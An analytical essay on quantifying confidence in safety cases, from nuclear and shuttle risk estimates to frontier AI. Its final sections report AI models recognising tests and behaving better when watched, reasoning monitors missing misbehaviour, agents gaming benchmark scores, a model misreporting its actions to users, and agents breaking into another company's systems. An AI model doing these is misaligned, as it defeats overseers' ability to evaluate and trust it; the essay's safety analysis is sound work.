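Bishop and colleagues trace the reasoning behind their bound to the licensing of Sizewell B. The limit for its primary protection system was originally one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The regulators accepted a looser limit of one in 1,000, which later testing supported. But Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessors had been in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

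### How often calculated risks have been wrong

Nobody has a reliable count of flawed safety arguments, so Ord and colleagues look at mistakes in scientific papers instead. One study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Most of these errors probably matter little, and a major safety case gets more checking than an ordinary paper. But given these error rates, it is hard to defend the claim that a safety argument has only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed.

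Comparing predicted accidents with real ones is more direct. In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Power reactors around the world have now run for roughly that long, about a quarter of it in the United States. Five reactors have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The table shows how likely such a record would be if the estimate were right for every reactor and accidents happened independently.

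| What to count | Observed | Expected | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | about 1 | 26% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately makes the estimate look worse than it should, because their meltdowns had a common cause, a tsunami. There is also a case for leaving out Chernobyl, because the study examined American reactors of a different design. On the other hand, some analysts would add partial meltdowns in smaller or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Engineers have improved their plants after each major accident, so the historical rate may overstate the risk today. The record gives some reason to suspect that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors,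 but it cannot show by how much.

The Space Shuttle's record is much clearer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that estimates of the risk ranged from about one loss in 100 flights, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, Challenger's and Columbia's in 2003. That is about one loss in 68 flights, with a 95 percent interval from one in 560 to one in 19. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers' figure had been.

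The average doesn't show how the risk changed as NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after each disaster. A later NASA analysis put the risk at about one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. The first 24 flights all returned safely, but if the analysis is right, the chance of that was only 8 percent. Either the early crews were lucky or the analysis overstated the risk. Both the average and the later analysis put the risk well above the managers' estimate.

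An estimate that low also makes every further precaution look pointless. At one loss in 100,000 flights, a precaution that prevented every loss would have saved about 0.001 shuttles over the whole programme. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites Challenger as a case where managers relied on such numbers although engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold.

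### Adding a second argument

One response to doubt about an argument is to add another that does not depend on the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for doing this, since its conclusion is wrong only if three arguments all fail. First, any black holes would evaporate at once. Second, black holes that did not evaporate could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely under current physics. Third, black holes that lasted and lost their charge would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

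Arguments can fail together, however, just as backup systems can. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Two arguments, or legs, support the claim. Engineers test the system on 4,602 demands and see no failures, and they prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. The test may be misleading if the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, is wrong, and the proof may be misleading if the specification is wrong. These doubts are connected because people who misunderstood the specification may also build a faulty oracle.

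In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the oracle has a 50 percent chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, and a 12.5 percent chance if the specification is right. The proof alone leaves 12 percent doubt about the claim, and the test alone leaves 7.4 percent. The two together leave 6.2 percent, so adding the proof to the test reduces the doubt by only about a sixth. Multiplying the separate doubts would have given 0.9 percent.

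The gain is larger in Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, where each leg alone leaves 12 percent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 percent. They describe the doubts about the oracle and the specification as positively linked, but the probabilities they list make the oracle less likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong (29 percent against 62 percent). If the link were equally strong in the other direction, their formula would give about 9 percent doubt, so a second leg would still help, but much less.

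A successful proof can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a program will always pass a proof against a wrong specification, whereas a program with faults will usually fail against a correct one. With the figures from the first example, a successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 20 to 33 percent, before the test is considered. It also makes faults less likely if the specification is right, and this usually matters more. But if a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, the proof can cast enough doubt on the test to leave the assessor slightly less confident than before. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold beliefs that would produce this result, which may come from simplifications in their model.

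In practice, a second argument should share as little as possible with the first. A second proof against the same specification would add very little here, but an independent review of the specification could strengthen both arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also mentions diverse arguments as a possible way to raise confidence in AI systems.

### Calculating confidence in a whole safety case

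A full safety case may contain thousands of claims and pieces of evidence. Researchers have proposed methods for combining the confidence in each into a single figure for the conclusion. Nešić et al. (2021) explain that a claim would be accepted if the calculated confidence exceeded a set threshold. Comparing the figure with and without a precaution might also show what that precaution contributes.

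Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of these methods and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts expected one method to make assessments more accurate. So Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs in the methods' own worked examples to see whether the results remained plausible. Nine methods gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable example to change.

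One of the nine, by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, calculates confidence that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The conclusion depends on A and B being the only hazards. In the original example, the assessor is 85 percent confident of this, and the method gives 89.46 percent confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway raised the 85 percent to 99.9 percent and then lowered it to 0.1 percent. The results were 89.996 and 86.404 percent. If c is the confidence that the list of hazards is complete, all three results fit

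confidence in safety = 0.864 + 0.036c

Even an assessor who was certain that the list of hazards was incomplete would be 86.4 percent confident that the system was safe. A more thorough search for hazards could raise the assessor's confidence by at most 3.6 percentage points, even though it might be the most valuable precaution available.

Another method can rate a safety argument highly even when the evidence about one hazard is bad. Graydon and Holloway describe a system with 21 hazards, where evidence strongly suggests that the engineers have not eliminated one of them. The method still gives the whole argument a sufficiency score of 0.765, high enough to accept it. If the analyst describes 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one large hazard, the score falls to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence are the same. An analyst could therefore make a system look safer by dividing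 its hazards into smaller ones, without adding any protection.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and dealing with any evidence against it. An argument with a hazard list that nobody believes, or with strong evidence of an uncontrolled hazard, would fail before the calculation. Their method would also multiply the confidence that A and B have been eliminated, which is 90 percent in this example, by the confidence that the list is complete. This gives 76.5 percent for the original example and 0.09 percent when the assessor is almost sure that the list is incomplete.

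Bloomfield and Rushby are less persuasive about dividing hazards. One version of their method averages the confidence in separate parts of an argument. If one part has 95 percent confidence and another 50 percent, the average is 72.5 percent. Replacing the first part with ten smaller ones, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. They call this example contrived, because the division should follow naturally from the argument and less evidence for each smaller part should mean less confidence in it. That may be true of test results divided into ten batches. But if the conclusion requires every part to be true, confidence in it cannot exceed 50 percent, however the analyst divides the rest.

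Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend two of their earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts. Both gave very low confidence for any large argument, almost regardless of its content. Bloomfield and Rushby now treat calculated confidence as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help most. Littlewood and Strigini argue more broadly for using probabilities. They consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows that there is little ground for confidence in a system before it goes into service, because the public ought to know.

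A method can avoid implausible results and still produce inaccurate figures. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents. The first test is feasible now, but the second would be very slow for systems that are already fairly safe. Distinguishing 99 percent confidence from 98 percent would take thousands of safety cases, just as comparing two good development standards would take thousands of programs.

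## Precautions that create new risks

A precaution can cause failures of its own. On a dangerous system this hardly matters, because the precaution prevents far more failures than it causes. But as a system gets safer, there are fewer failures left to prevent, while the precaution may remain just as hazardous, so eventually it does more harm than good.

Suppose a safety device removes half of a system's failures but causes one failure in every million uses. If p is the baseline failure rate, r the relative reduction, and h the rate at which the device causes failures, then

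net benefit = rp − h

| Failures per million uses without the device | Prevented by the device | Caused by the device | Total with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 501 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

The device breaks even when p equals h/r, which here is two failures per million uses. On a system that fails once in a million uses, it makes failures 50 percent more common. On a system ten times safer, it makes them more than ten times as common. (The same arithmetic applies to repairs that introduce new faults.)

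Detecting the harm in the fourth row by comparing outcomes would take about 78 million uses in each group. Engineers would need far fewer uses if they could tell which failures the device caused. By the rule of three, 6 million uses without such a failure would make them 95 percent confident that the device causes fewer than 0.5 failures per million uses, which is the number it prevents in that row. They would still need other evidence that it prevents half of the baseline failures.

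Even a simple precaution such as a parking brake can cause an accident. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, describe a 1993 accident in Norway in which a driver set off in a heavy locomotive without releasing the parking brake. After about ten kilometres he noticed smoke, stopped, and climbed down to release it. The locomotive rolled away backwards and hit a local train, killing several people. They also describe an accident that happened because the parking brake was not on. In 2010, an operator at a shunting yard released the track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons ran out of control down to Oslo's harbour. The wagons' own parking brake should have been on, but the yard's staff did not know the rule.

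### Added parts and unexpected interactions

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents result from small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw. He thought they were most likely in systems whose parts affect one another in complicated ways and where operators have little time to step in. A safety device adds parts to such a system, and those parts can interact with the rest.

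In 1966, a safety feature caused an accident at the Fermi 1 reactor. The designers had added zirconium plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel in case fuel ever melted and collected there. A plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The calculations for backup systems in earlier sections would miss this hazard, because they count how often a device fails when it is needed, and the plates caused the accident when they were not needed.

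The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about redundancy in 2004, using the guards at nuclear sites as his example. More guards should make theft less likely, but each new guard could also help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, going from 10 guards to 20 raises the chance of having at least one such guard from about 1 percent to 2 percent. Sagan also warned that guards may become less watchful if they expect others to notice an intruder, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

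Redundancy could backfire in these ways, but this doesn't show that it usually does. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting still made failures much rarer. An extra guard is more worrying than an extra program in a vote because a dishonest guard can do harm alone, while the other programs can usually outvote a single faulty one.

### Small changes and old safety evidence

After changing one part of a system, engineers usually analyse only the new part and reuse the existing safety evidence for the rest. Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues question this practice in *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* They accept that engineering depends on incremental design, to keep costs down and to preserve the reliability of earlier designs. It is much less clear that safety evidence can be built up the same way. Engineers can safely reuse old evidence only if it does not depend on anything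 the change affects.

MCAS, the software involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was itself added as a precaution. Boeing had put larger engines on an existing aircraft and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, and MCAS was meant to counter this. The first version could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it needed signals from two kinds of sensor before it acted. Boeing later extended it to low-speed flight, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and dropped one of the two signals. A single faulty sensor could then trigger a much larger movement.

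Each of these changes solved a particular handling problem. But in 2019, an international panel of regulators convened by the FAA found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. The panel recommended that regulators assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft.

Removing precautions one at a time creates a similar problem. Suppose a railway has three independent checks, each missing one mistake in 100. Together they let through one mistake in a million. Removing any one of them raises this to one in 10,000, which managers may find acceptable. But if three departments each remove a different check, assuming the other two remain, every mistake gets through. Elvik and Voll describe a milder case in Norway, where a conductor double-checks the signal before a passenger train departs. The railway dropped this check for freight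 trains, which carry only a driver. Elvik and Voll think it did so partly to cut costs and partly because it relied on the remaining barriers.

### When people rely on the precaution

People may also behave less carefully because a precaution protects them. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument in 1975 about the safety equipment that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without it, but Peltzman found no reduction in total deaths. He concluded that drivers took more risks in response, which offset the benefit to people inside cars, partly by causing more pedestrian deaths.

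Later measurements have varied. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without antilock brakes. Drivers with the new brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as the others, so their driving offset roughly all of the brakes' benefit. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater use of belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. One difference may be that antilock brakes change how a car responds in ordinary driving, while a driver notices little benefit from a seat belt until there is a crash.

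Norwegian train drivers have also adapted to automatic train control, which on most lines brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast. Elvik and Voll quote a driver from an earlier study who admitted using it "now and then for automatic stopping". Trains in Norway passed red signals almost 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011. In most cases a technical fault had turned the signal red when the track ahead was clear, and such false alarms could make drivers take red signals less seriously. Yet none of the thousands of overruns since 2000 had led to a collision.

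The automatic brake can be well worth having even if drivers rely on it. Suppose a careful driver misses one red signal in 10,000, and the brake fails to stop the train one time in 1,000. If having the brake makes drivers five times as likely to miss a signal, trains will run past one red signal in 2 million, compared with one in 10,000 without the brake. Drivers would have to become a thousand times as likely to miss a signal to cancel the benefit. But where the brake is missing or broken and the driver doesn't know it, the less careful driver would run past one red signal in 2,000, five times as many as before the railway installed automatic braking.

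### Does safety stop improving?

The French safety researcher René Amalberti generalised these concerns in 2001, in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*. He argued that when a system approaches one disaster per ten million events, the methods that made it safe stop helping and may do harm. Engineers investigate each accident, remove the errors behind it and add rules to prevent a repeat. But in a very safe system, the remaining accidents have little in common, so understanding one does little to help predict the next. The rules accumulate and make the system rigid. People also need to make some errors to learn how to recover from them, so removing every error can leave them less able to cope.

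Elvik and Voll looked for these problems on Norway's railways, where the accident rate fell by more than 80 percent between 1962 and 2011. They estimated that by the end of that period the railways could expect 0.17 fatal train accidents a year. At that rate, detecting whether a precaution halved fatal accidents would take about 275 years with the precaution and another 275 without it. The accident rate rose in 2010 and 2011 after four unusually good years, but they could not tell whether progress had stopped or the good years had been lucky.

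The railways had also encouraged staff to report incidents, and the number of reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. As with other near-miss counts, the rise may reflect better reporting rather than more hazards. Because there were about 500 reports for every accident, Elvik and Voll worried that managers might stop taking the reports seriously. This fits Amalberti's claim that familiar methods become less informative, but it doesn't show that those methods had stopped preventing accidents.

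Commercial aviation provides far more data. A 2024 study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reported by MIT News, found that flying had become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s. If that pace held until 2001, when Amalberti wrote, a passenger's risk of death that year was about one in 2.4 million per boarding. According to Fortune (2025), the study's estimates were one in 7.9 million for 2008 to 2017 and one in 13.7 million for 2018 to 2022. So the risk probably fell by more than 80 percent after 2001, with no obvious slowdown.

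More recent figures are less encouraging. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, emphasises the fall in fatal accidents shown in the table's second row. The last two rows come from its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). Fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so an accident that kills half of them counts as half an accident.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
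|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death per boarding | 1 in 7.9 million (2008–2017) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–2022) | −42% |
| Fatal accidents | 1 per 3.5 million flights (2012–2016) | 1 per 5.6 million (2021–2025) | −38% |
| Fatality risk per million flights | 0.12 (2016–2020) | 0.12 (2021–2025) | none |
| All accidents per million flights | 1.36 (2016–2020) | 1.27 (2021–2025) | −7% |

If flying became twice as safe every decade, each rate would fall by 29 percent in five years. Fatality risk did not fall, but it depends on so few accidents that chance could hide a real improvement. Two accidents accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths on board in 2025. The two five-year averages are consistent with anything from a fall of about 45 percent in the underlying risk to a rise of about 80 percent.

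The rate of all accidents is better evidence of a slowdown, because there were more than 200 in each period. The 95 percent interval for the change in this rate runs from a fall of 22 percent to a rise of 12 percent, which excludes the earlier pace of decline. The five-year average has stayed between 1.25 and 1.31 since 2021. However, most of these accidents killed nobody, and inflation distorts the count. IATA counts aircraft damage as an accident if it exceeds $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not raised the dollar figure since 2005, so less severe damage now qualifies.

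A worldwide average is also a poor test of what happens when the risk is near one disaster in ten million flights, because it includes many airlines that can still improve by using methods that already work elsewhere. African airlines had about 50 times as many accidents per flight as those in North Asia over the last five years. IATA's members are a better test. Their fatality risk averaged 0.03 per million flights from 2021 to 2025, the equivalent of losing everyone on board once in 33 million flights. They made about 125 million flights in those years, so at Amalberti's level of one in ten million they would have had about 12 such losses instead of about four. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

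Safety therefore did not level off at one disaster in ten million flights, at least for these airlines. Progress may have slowed since about 2020, but the accident rates cannot show why, or whether each new rule helped.

### Delaying failure until AI is more powerful

A precaution could also do harm by working as intended. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk, she will climb higher first and the fall may kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

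They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

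If all four premises are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

The first premise is very strong. Suppose instead that AI becomes more powerful for only ten years, and that the risk of failure then ends. If the harm from a failure grows by 50% each year, the expected harm from the first failure depends on the yearly chance of failure as follows, where one unit is the harm a failure would do in the first year.

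| Chance of failure each year | Chance of any failure in ten years | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 65% | 5.5 |
| 2% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |

Here, a safety measure that lowers the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 percent almost triples the expected harm, because failures come later and do more harm, which outweighs their being less likely. But lowering the chance from 50 to 1 percent nearly halves the expected harm, and further reductions help more. The argument is therefore a reason to be wary of weak safety measures, but it counts against all safety measures only if failure is inevitable.

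In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "optimism" to mean the hope that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can become. Near-perfect safety requires precise control, but powerful systems can do great damage without any precision. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can reach the bottom row of the table, but they don't make failure certain, particularly if AI stops becoming more powerful. As the paper discusses, this could happen if scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI or if humanity bans the research.

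The third premise does not apply to some safety measures. A pause in development, for example, keeps AI from becoming more powerful, which is like persuading the climber to come down. Other measures reduce the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if they let the climber go higher, because she could grab them as she fell. But they warn that measures to limit damage may also change when failures happen. If harm grows steeply with time, spreading failures over a wider range of dates adds more harm by delaying some than it prevents by making others happen sooner.

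The argument also considers only the first failure, and a small early failure may not prevent a larger one later. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first attack hits the town and is therefore worse, but fewer people die overall. They reply that with AI, a small disaster might make a larger one less likely by prompting people to take more care.

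Leaving out a safety measure so that a small disaster can serve as a warning only helps if people respond well to that disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that they are prepared to take full advantage of such warnings. If they aren't, leaving out the measure just adds an early disaster to the later one.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse for the same reason. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers would keep their knowledge and computers after a failure. Unless they chose to stop, the next failure could come from a more powerful system whether or not anyone had prevented the first.

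## Safety cases for frontier AI systems

Some failures of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are common enough for developers to measure how well a safeguard works against them. This is harder to measure for rare, severe failures, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The premise that a system is already fairly safe may also not hold for frontier AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

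### Failures common enough to count

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could train bad behaviour out of other models. The ten kinds they studied included deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and then tried to improve them. The agents never saw the test questions.

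Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If the score is the share of answers without a failure, the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes is the relative reduction in failures. On one benchmark, a small model kept to its source in 57.7 percent of answers and failed in 42.3 percent. A method that closed half the gap would halve those failures. Detecting that change would take about 70 answers from each version of the model, compared with 47 million uses when failures occur once in a million.

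Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve all of them. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another scores 40 percent, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent on average over several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had not been trying to improve. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on these benchmarks as well, and the selected methods still worked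 on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study was less able to detect side effects. It rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it tested each ability with only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could usually pass unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed this check, although they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

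A benchmark also cannot measure the absolute benefit, because its questions are meant to provoke failures and the baseline failure rate in ordinary use may be far lower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. (An earlier version of their paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title limits the claim to well-characterised failures.) Forecasting from the worst test results, as Jones and colleagues did, can extend measurement to somewhat rarer failures, but only if the tests resemble real use.

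### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use if it can tell the two apart. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of tests a model showed signs of recognising as tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one run.

A model's ability to recognise tests can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise. If extra training raises recognition from 2 to 20.6 percent and changes nothing else, misbehaviour in the tests falls from 9.8 to 7.9 percent. The training seems to have prevented 19 percent of failures, but users will see no improvement. A larger test would make these figures more precise but would not correct the error.

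Developers can check whether a method makes a model more likely to recognise tests. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on larger models, the researchers also rejected any method that did. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so this check can miss some cases.

Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long-running tasks, who saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a similar warning from Anthropic in November 2026. A model may refuse a harmful request made directly, then help if the user works up to it over several messages. A safeguard that raises the refusal rate on single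 questions might do nothing to prevent this.

### Safeguards that miss the same failures

Developers often respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding others. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) might fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques, so it cannot establish how often techniques fail together. They recommend that researchers prioritize techniques likely to fail under different conditions from the leading ones.

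A monitor may look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes down while it works. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Suppose that a model trained not to misbehave still does so in one task in 1,000, and that the monitor missed 5 percent of misbehaviour when engineers tested it on a model without that training. If the training and the monitor fail independently, one task in 20,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But the training may have removed mainly the misbehaviour that the model used to write about. If the monitor misses half of what remains, rather than 5 percent, one task in 2,000 goes wrong unnoticed.

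Chen and colleagues' checks could share a weakness because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods, inspected the code for rule-breaking before each run, and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If Claude fails to recognise some other kind of cheating, all three steps could have missed it. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

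### How much harm is there to prevent?

A safeguard against misuse can prevent only the harm that the model would otherwise have added, and nobody has measured that harm well for biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those who could use language models, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those who could not.

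These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95 percent interval runs from 78 percent fewer successes with a language model to 2.8 times as many. A safeguard that blocked all help from the models could have prevented none of the successes among people using them, if the models gave no useful help, or almost two-thirds, if they made success 2.8 times as likely. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate, and by the time it finished, developers would have released more capable models.

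The result also depends on what researchers measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On one benchmark, which asked for long answers about viruses, novices did about as well without a language model.

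Both results may be right, because a novice can get better answers from a model and still be unable to carry out the laboratory work. But a developer who estimated a safeguard's benefit from the computer tasks could greatly overstate it, and one who relied on the laboratory trial could miss a benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

### New models and old experience

Experience with a model in use would help with some of these problems, but developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, 2026, and the one for Claude Opus 5 less than four weeks later.

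A few weeks may be enough to collect a long record of short conversations. If a model has a million conversations a day for 60 days without a particular failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 20 million. Long tasks provide far less evidence. A thousand copies of a model that each spend a week on a task complete about 8,600 tasks in 60 days, which only puts the failure rate below one in 2,900. Both calculations assume that somebody would notice the failure.

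A developer can apply old evidence to a new model if the two are similar enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 does this in part. Anthropic had already judged that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions). The *System Card* reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

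Comparing capabilities is reasonable because a less capable model can usually do less damage, but it doesn't show that the new model behaves as well as the old one. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. OpenAI found the problem in tests before release, but would have missed it by relying on evidence about the earlier model's honesty.

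### What "very low" risk means

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and defined "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. A developer can meet this standard by showing that the total risk is below a limit, without working out what each safeguard contributes.

Anthropic rates alignment risk in words. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 rates the overall risk of sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the rating for Opus 5 was also very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

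The qualifications are useful because the label alone would not show the increase. Suppose "very low" covers every risk between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. A new model could be 50 times as dangerous as the last one and receive the same rating. A safeguard that removed 98 percent of the risk could also leave the rating unchanged.

The report on Opus 4.6 gives several reasons for its rating. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The report also lists internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's goals. These reasons interact. For example, the benefit of monitoring depends on how likely the model is to have dangerous goals. Suppose a model with such goals has a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm without monitoring and a 2 percent chance with it. If the chance of dangerous goals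 is 1 percent, monitoring lowers the total risk from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. If that chance is one in 10,000, monitoring lowers the total risk from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000, a benefit a hundred times smaller. The overall rating does not distinguish between these cases.

People can also agree on a risk rating while disagreeing about how to reach it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement gives some reassurance about the overall risk, but the dispute about the method makes it harder to tell which safeguards kept the risk low.

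### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has described its safeguards in more detail. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises its three parts:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding the model for cheating, and developers should track whether it recognises tests and set limits that block further progress.
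- Containment should keep the model inside isolated computer environments, which developers repeatedly try to break out of in order to find gaps.
- Monitoring should detect misbehaviour as it happens, alert a person, and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm.

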